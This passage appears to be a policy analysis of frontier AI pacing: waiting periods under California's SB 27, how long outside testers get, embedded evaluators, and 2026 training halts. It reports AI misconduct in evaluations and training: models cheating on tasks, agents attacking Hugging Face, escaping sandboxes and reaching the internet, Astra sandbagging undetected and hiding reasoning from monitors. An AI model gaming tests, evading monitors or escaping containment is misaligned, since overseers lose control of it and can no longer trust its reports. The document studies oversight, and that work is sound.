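The lag is one of two limits that SB 27 would impose from April 1, 2027. The other would cap the share of computing power that a company may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves this percentage blank too. Both limits would apply to "very large" developers, meaning those that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 calculations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months.

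These companies would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their computing power between safety research and making models more capable. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could set other limits on the pace of progress or require companies to devote a minimum share of computing power to safety. In *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses it but says he would not have a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that risk is worth taking because self-improving AI could be less than a year away.

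### How much a wait slows progress

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because the wait applies to each new AI model in turn. But they are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

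The effect is small because research does not stop during the wait. Researchers go on working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. A simple formula, much cruder than the AI Futures model, shows how this works. If research runs at speed v with the new model and at the lower speed u with the old one, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − u / v)

days of progress, provided the next model takes longer than w days to build. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, researchers need 60 days to do what they could have done in 40, so a 60-day wait costs them 20 days. A 14-day wait costs less than five. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, the 60-day wait costs five or six days.

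Häggström made a similar estimate using assumptions that favour the policy. He assumed that AI would escape human control after six more generations of models and that research would stop completely during each 14-day wait, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. If researchers instead keep working with a model that is two-thirds as fast, the six waits delay research by only 28 days. Under the same assumptions, six 60-day waits delay it by 120 days. This figure is close to Gould and Bostock's 126 days by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen, but the formula shows why their result is so much smaller than a year.

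It also shows when a wait would have more effect. If each new model made research ten times as fast as the last one did, a 60-day wait would set research back 54 days, because researchers using the old model would do only what the new one would let them do in six. Models might also arrive so quickly that several were waiting at once, leaving researchers with one that was two or three generations old. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect a wait to work best after AI has fully automated AI research, and a cap on computing power to have a stronger immediate effect.

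In that later period, a wait limits how fast the feedback loop can run, because each model must finish its wait before it can help build the next. The loop can repeat at most about six times a year with a 60-day wait, and about 26 times with a 14-day wait. IFP describes a worrying scenario in which AI makes jumps as large as Mythos every week or every day. A 60-day wait would rule out a loop that fast, though it would do little to slow a company that releases a major model every few months. Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away, and the comparison fits best here.

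Lifland's own estimates, also from the AI Futures model, separate two milestones.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay is greater for the later milestone, as one would expect if waiting matters more once AI does the research. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the 60-to-90-day row generous because the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. A real law would start later and probably cover only larger improvements, so it would achieve less. He stresses that the figures are medians from wide ranges.

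The two sets of estimates agree, but they come from the same model, so they do not confirm each other. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the model's assumptions. In the AI Futures model, computing power grows by about 180% a year whatever progress AI makes, and AI rapidly gets better at "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. When ronbodkin assumed that one part of this judgement, knowing whether a good test score will lead to something useful in the real world, would improve only a sixth as fast, the predicted date for AI that outperforms top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is several times larger than the effect of a 60-day wait. Nobody can say with confidence that a wait would delay progress by four months rather than two or eight, but continuing research with a slightly older AI model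 will limit the delay under almost any assumptions.

### Objections

Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay or avoid doing so whatever its competitors do. He notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days but will not adopt that period alone. Amodei thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable and that safe AI is possible. Lifland is more favourable to the 14-day wait because it gives a company practice with the technique, but he wants longer periods and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

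A 14-day hold is hard to defend as a way of slowing AI down, except as a trial, but it is much better as a period for testing. It could reveal problems in short tasks that a one-day review, like that of Mythos Preview, would probably miss. Anthropic would get this benefit only if it extended the hold to all internal use and filled the time with tests, and its commitment doesn't require it to do either.

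A rule can also be easy to get round. Lifland and colleagues, who support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, list several ways to get round that bill. It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Methods improve so quickly that a new model below that threshold may already outperform the older, larger models allowed after a lag of several months. A company could therefore do its research with small new models and never wait. It could also let a start-up do the research with its latest model, since start-ups would face no lag, and then benefit from the results.

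Lifland and colleagues would remove or revise the size exemption. annawang's design instead covers a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It exempts models below a minimum level of ability, so that harmless ones are not covered. Capability is a better test of danger than size but is harder to apply, because someone has to measure the model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. If the developer does the measuring, it has a reason to find only a modest improvement. annawang would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption but has not decided how.

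SB 27's enforcement provisions are currently weak. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and independent checks of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limits take effect. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill does not yet specify the percentage. A company just large enough to be covered spends about $2.7 million a day on frontier research, so a $1 million daily fine would be a significant penalty. For a company that spends ten times as much, the fine's deterrent effect will depend on the percentage.

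Mowshowitz argues that SB 27 puts frontier companies at a disadvantage because its main restrictions apply only to them. He expects critics to object, as they often do to safety rules, that the bill favours large companies because small ones can't afford to comply. He is right about the bill as written, since a start-up spending less than $1 billion on frontier research would face neither the lag nor the cap. But this exemption also makes the start-up route around the rule possible. A lower spending limit would narrow the loophole but burden smaller firms. A ban on large developers using research that others did with models still under a lag would target the problem more directly, but would be hard to enforce.

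annawang's design could cost small firms more, because it covers models by ability rather than by their developer's budget. A large company can move staff and chips to other projects during the wait, while a firm with one model may have little else to do. The overlap between filing and training reduces the cost for both. So does the minimum level of ability, since few small firms build models near the frontier.

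The hardest objection is that a law binding every American company would remove the fear of losing to a domestic competitor that does not wait, but would not bind companies in China. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees that the country should not simply lose the race, but thinks its lead is much shorter than the many years that safety would require, so a large slowdown will probably need an international agreement.

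They disagree less about waiting periods than this suggests. If the estimates are roughly right, a 60-day wait would use up about four months of the American lead. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the lead and how well the company uses the time. A four-month delay with no extra testing or safety research would help rivals and achieve little.

A developer could run two waits at once, one for each aim. It could ban all internal use except testing for the first 14 days, then allow ordinary work but keep the model out of AI research until day 60. Because the periods overlap, the 14-day ban would not delay research any further, but staff would have to do their other work with the previous model for those two weeks. If the new model would have made them 1.5 times as fast, they would lose a little under five days' work.

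## How much time do outside testers need, and how much do they get?

A developer decides how long to test its own model before release, and also how long outside testers can use it. The outside testers' access window has ranged from three working days to four weeks, according to figures published by companies or testers. Testers can easily run an automated benchmark in three days, but a trial with human participants can take more than four weeks.

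### How long each kind of test takes

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the common methods are benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software usually marks. If a model needs three minutes for each of 1,000 questions and the tester runs 100 copies at once, the whole set takes half an hour. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview left time for about a dozen quick checks. Anthropic gave METR (2026) scores on 212 benchmarks for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

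Tests of agents on long tasks take days or weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful attack on AISI's hardest network lasted 15.4 hours, and a tester needs many attempts. The attempts can run in parallel overnight, but people then have to read what the model did. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of published testing times, lists three weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 and two weeks for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model.

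The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the reading matters. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

In red-teaming, people search for weaknesses as an attacker would. This can take a few days or several weeks, depending on how much they try to cover. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it on red-teaming. Microsoft's red team, with more than 70 experts, spent several weeks on successive checkpoints of GPT-5. Microsoft is not an independent tester, however, because it is a major investor in OpenAI.

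Controlled trials take longest, usually weeks or months. In the Forum's example, one group works through steps for making a pathogen with an AI model's help, and another does so with only a web search. The difference between the groups indicates how much the model adds. Researchers have to recruit both groups, and running more copies of a model doesn't speed up laboratory work. More powerful models may appear before a trial ends, as happened at Anthropic, so a developer that wants such evidence before a release will usually have to get it from an earlier model.

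### The windows that testers have had

miclchen compiled the collection with help from Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers who need verified figures to consult the original documents. METR gives the same four-week figure for GPT-5 in its own report. The table adds the two ten-day windows that METR reported in September 2026, for Mythos 5.1 and, in a separate summary by METR (2026), for Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio, which appears in one row, is a non-profit that tests models for biological risks. The last column converts each figure to working days.

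| Model and release | Tester | Published figure | Working days, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most |
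| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

These figures may not be typical, because many companies and testers never publish how long the testing lasted. They also mix how long a tester had the model with how long it spent testing. For example, METR had GPT-5 for four weeks before release but tested it for three.

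The usual standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI. According to it, testers "often" need at least 20 business days for a "substantially novel" system, and the European Union's code of practice uses the same number. In the table, only GPT-5's testing window was that long, and six of the eleven windows were six working days or shorter.

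That comparison is a little harsh. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by about ten weeks, and a developer could argue that it was not substantially novel. Testers who already have working tests for one model can often run them on its successor within days. But the argument fails if the old tests no longer work on the new model, and testers can't be sure whether they work until they try them.

METR had this problem in June 2026, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model did too well for the tasks to show an upper limit. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks, so more days of access alone would not have solved the problem. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of background trends and information from Anthropic.

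By September, METR was relying even more on what Anthropic told it. Its main evidence on Mythos 5.1 was the 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, along with background trends. METR supplemented this evidence with its own tests, and for Opus 5.5 it ran five tasks. This is a sensible way to use ten days, but an outside evaluation is a weaker check on the developer when it rests mainly on the developer's own measurements.

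### Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, which means secretly working against their developers to pursue goals nobody gave them. Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second on Monday, January 26. Anthropic released the model ten days later, on February 5. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

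Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo concluded that it would need further experiments, which it expected to take "a significant amount of time" to develop. AISI had three working days with the same model and CAISI had a week, but neither could replace a finding from Apollo on scheming.

Apollo was right to decline if it thought it had too little evidence, because a hurried report that found no scheming would have reassured readers more than it should have. But declining also meant that Apollo's work could do little to inform the release. A warning that a tester has not finished is useful only if the developer is willing to wait or restrict the model in the meantime.

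The case also shows why tests of behaviour can take longer than tests of ability. A tester can run a prepared set of programming tasks on the first day. A tester looking for scheming may find that the new model recognises the existing tests, and would then have to design more realistic ones and check that they work. If Apollo had received a rough checkpoint in December, it could have started that work before the final model existed.

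Other outsiders examined Opus 4.6 in more depth after its release. Anthropic's report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work was dated February 11. METR (2026) reviewed that report and a revised version, and published its review on March 12, five weeks after the release. In May, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic had written about the risk of Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating AI research. Both reviews could influence safeguards and later models, but they came too late to affect the decision to release Opus 4.6.

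### Counting back from a release date

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday, November 1, 2027, and wants to give outside testers 20 working days. Each of the other steps also needs time, and five working days is a modest allowance.

| Dates in 2027 | Step | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| September 13–17 | Set up access and check that the testers' tools work | 5 |
| September 20–October 15 | Test the model | 20 |
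| October 18–22 | Write up the findings and check them for confidential details | 5 |
| October 25–29 | Decide whether to release, and adjust safeguards | 5 |
| November 1 | Release | |

The near-final checkpoint therefore has to be ready by September 13, seven weeks before release. The deadline would be September 27 if testing took ten days, or October 6 if it took three.

This calendar leaves no time to fix problems that the testers find. If the developer might need two weeks to retrain the model and the testers another week to check the result, the checkpoint has to be ready by August 23. If a 12-week trial with human participants replaced the 20 days of testing, the checkpoint would have to be ready by July 19, even without time for retraining and rechecking.

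GPT-5 had the longest testing window in the table, but little time passed between the first results and the release. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on Friday, August 1. OpenAI released the model the following Thursday, which left three full working days in between, hardly enough to fix a serious problem.

With Claude Mythos 5.2, there was much more time to act on outside testers' findings. METR (2026) dated its observations September 23, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on November 9. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Such early results are useful only if the model changes little before release.

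### When the tested checkpoint is not the released model

An early checkpoint gives outside testers more time, but the developer may then change the model in ways they never see. METR tested a snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that it later called "Model 3 Early", and it also worked with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

How long a result stays valid depends on the test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring maximum capabilities after a model has learned to follow instructions but before the developer adds safeguards, so an early post-training checkpoint may be a good choice for these tests unless later reinforcement learning adds skills. Results from safeguard tests go out of date faster. The Forum advises repeating these tests whenever the developer changes the training data or the protections, fine-tunes the model further, or gives it a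 new tool. Tests for scheming also need to be repeated after further training.

Developers can give outside testers more time by sharing an early version of the model before the final one. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Testers can then do the slow work on the early version and spend the last few days repeating part of it on the final one.

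That repeat has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose the early checkpoint solves 40 of 100 tasks and the launch candidate solves 50. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A rise of 10 points could therefore be luck. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A tester with only two or three days for the repeat should therefore use many short tasks that software can mark and save the long ones for cases where the scores have moved.

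Testers also need the right version of the model. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning. A tester with only the final checkpoint could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers cannot answer every question by testing for longer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. METR made a similar point after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It thought that if a future model misbehaved less in tests, outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems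 to tell whether the model had become safer or merely better at hiding its misbehaviour.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model through training, internal use and release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a step toward this. It assessed whether AI agents inside several companies could have started running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies release models.

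Several heads of AI companies endorsed embedding evaluators in September 2026. More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise, give them full editorial control, and never tie payment to the findings.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can require certain redactions, however, and it supplies the team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments,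 although companies give it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a narrower task.

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
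- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

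OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

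Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work. But he argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce's description of its terms supports him. The six-week window is still longer than any in the table, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more worrying, because tests before release come too late for those models.

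Employee-like access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence either. On November 5, METR published its first major assessment from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it could freely share its broad conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

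A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the missing details could help other AI developers move faster. She declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research could spread the danger METR was measuring, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points where its evidence matters most.

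Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation, because a tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. He also objects that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs and pending offers. The first problem could be worse for embedded evaluators, whose work depends entirely on staying inside the company. METR's recent reports are somewhat reassuring, since METR publicly criticised Anthropic while working there, but a rule protecting access after a critical report would be better than relying on evaluators to risk losing it.

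### Old evidence in new reports

Continuing access also doesn't ensure prompt reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated October 20, 2026, gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they considered the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

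That claim described the risk as of July 15, and the review appeared 14 weeks later, after Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had come out. If abilities grew at the rate AISI estimated in February for hacking tasks, models could complete tasks about 1.6 times as long by October as they could in July. A conclusion that depended on limited ability in July was therefore a poor guide to the risk in October.

The review appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement but did not test it. Jurkovic and colleagues had started under older terms and worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

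METR had much deeper access for its next review, and its findings were more worrying. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after the date in question. By then, most of the lead time that such a warning is meant to give may have passed.

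## What happens when a test result is alarming?

A developer that gets an alarming result can postpone a training run, stop one that has started, train a smaller model, strengthen its safeguards before going further, or restrict who uses the model and for what. How disruptive each response is depends on the model's stage of development.

| Response | Before training | During training | When the model is ready for release |
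|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the run | Chips need other work, and the launch slips | Possible only for later stages, such as reinforcement learning | Possible only for the next model |
| Stop the run | Nothing to stop | Idle chips and a later launch, or no model at all if the run never resumes | Nothing to stop |
| Train a smaller model | A weaker product | A weaker product, and perhaps a fresh start | A second training run |
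| Strengthen safeguards first | Little, if the work runs alongside planning | Experiments wait until they meet the new standard | A later launch, and extra computing power for monitoring |
| Restrict use | Nothing to restrict | Staff lose the model's help | Lost sales, and obstacles for legitimate users |

A developer that stops a training run can resume it from the last checkpoint, so the run isn't wasted. A company that spends $1 billion a year on frontier research would lose about $38 million in a two-week halt if everything stood idle, and less if it used the chips for other work. Switching to a smaller model is cheapest before the run starts. Midway through, the developer may be able to post-train an earlier checkpoint and release that instead, but it will have paid for a larger model than it needed.

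Running safeguards also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

Restricting access to a model can give a developer time to improve its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that a limited group of staff used internally. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

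### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Test results are often ambiguous, so a developer also needs a rule for what to do when they are unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. It released the model with the stronger protections that its policy required above the threshold, including filters aimed at such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights.

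Under this rule, a developer needs evidence of safety to avoid the extra protections, whereas a rule that waits for proof of danger lets an uncertain model through. The choice makes sense when protections are much cheaper than holding the model back. In the earlier worked example, a late hold loses 12, and a dangerous model does 30 units of harm after the late test. Suppose stronger safeguards cost 3 and prevent 60% of that harm. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, the expected losses from that point on are

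- 30p if the developer releases the model as planned
- 3 + 12p if it releases the model with stronger safeguards
- 12 if it holds the model back

Stronger safeguards are the best choice when p is between about 17% and 75%. After a bad result from the late test, p is two in three, and the loss is 20 for releasing the model as planned, 11 for adding safeguards and 12 for holding the model. Safeguards are therefore slightly better than a hold. But if they prevented only 40% of the harm, their loss would rise to 15, and the developer should hold the model instead. A developer that responds to an alarming capability test by adding safeguards therefore has to test them before relying on them.

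The rule also becomes less informative as models improve. Once quick tests can no longer rule out danger in any new model, as has largely happened in biology, the stronger protections become standard. That is practical for filters. But a company that stopped training whenever it couldn't rule out danger might never train again, so it needs a higher threshold or better tests for deciding when to halt.

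OpenAI now applies similar reasoning to individual alarms during training. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### GPT-6 Astra, from first alarm to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is the best-documented case of a company acting on an alarming result before release. OpenAI first paused training before it had that result. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and later that month paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release, including some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part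 in the attack.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its framework. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

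By then, OpenAI had weights worth stealing. Its framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, but some of its work with Astra had not met the standard the company now thought necessary. If Astra was already Critical when the tests began, OpenAI had protected it too little for some time. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model. The company still had to decide when, and with what protections.

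Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, asked whether OpenAI had caught the problem in time. She noted that the company's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, though with safeguards deliberately lowered. The alarm came early enough to change the release but late for securing development, because the dangerous version already existed.

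**August 18.** OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt, which had already ended. It said it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Many other Astra projects remained on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The company still knew only that Astra "may" be Critical, but it had not yet committed the computing power for the largest run. Holding back that run was the step in this sequence closest to the schedule that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which evidence from smaller runs informs the decision to start a large one.

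On **August 28**, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it did so after introducing new safety and security requirements. That is a reasonable condition for containing a dangerous model, but it doesn't establish whether a stronger version would behave well. The company committed the computing power four days before it told the public how dangerous the existing version was.

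On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

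This evidence was far stronger than the evidence the company had on August 7, but the same announcement said Astra's safeguards were sufficient and release would come soon. The rating therefore affected the terms of the release more than the decision to go ahead. Only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI accepted that its safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

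OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that businesses got access first. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it over the following week. OpenAI therefore had only days to learn from the first group before admitting the next, which is a very short trial by the standards of the economic models that favour limited release. The separate limit on hacking abilities gave the company more time where the danger was greatest.

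The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's own refusals at least once. The release therefore depended heavily on the filters and account monitoring around the model.

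OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the systems around them when given a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised readers to consider these results together with the evidence that the model can recognise tests.

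Another finding weakened the case for relying on monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. The conditions were artificial, and Astra broke fewer safety rules overall than its predecessor. Still, a company that responds to an alarming result by adding monitoring should be worried if the same model is harder to monitor.

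OpenAI delayed training and release, spent heavily on security, and withheld some abilities from most customers, but the timing of the first tests limited what it could do. If OpenAI had expected, before training began, that the model would be Critical, it could have moved the work to secure systems first. Instead, it had to stop experiments and move them one by one.

### The halts and delays of 2026

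Another failure occurred less than five weeks after OpenAI's August measures. On September 20, an agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

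OpenAI also decided not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had testers attack the system again. These conditions are better than a fixed date because a company can wait two weeks without fixing anything. Training resumed on October 1 with the internet blocked, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. The wider halt was somewhat shorter because it began after the incident.

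OpenAI kept working on its products during the halt. On September 29, it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Customers can therefore get more AI agents during a training halt, while the developer is still repairing the systems that confine its unreleased ones.

On August 19, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traced the pause to two incidents that the company had reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an AISI test. Anthropic said the model had continued to believe it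 was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

| Halt or delay | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | Hugging Face attack and Astra's early results | Largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Longer than two weeks |
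| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from September 20 | Agent reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Up to 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

Four of these five came after something had already gone wrong. The exception is Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January, which Amodei called proactive. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, he said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. It is also the only one of the five that came before pretraining, when a developer has the most options.

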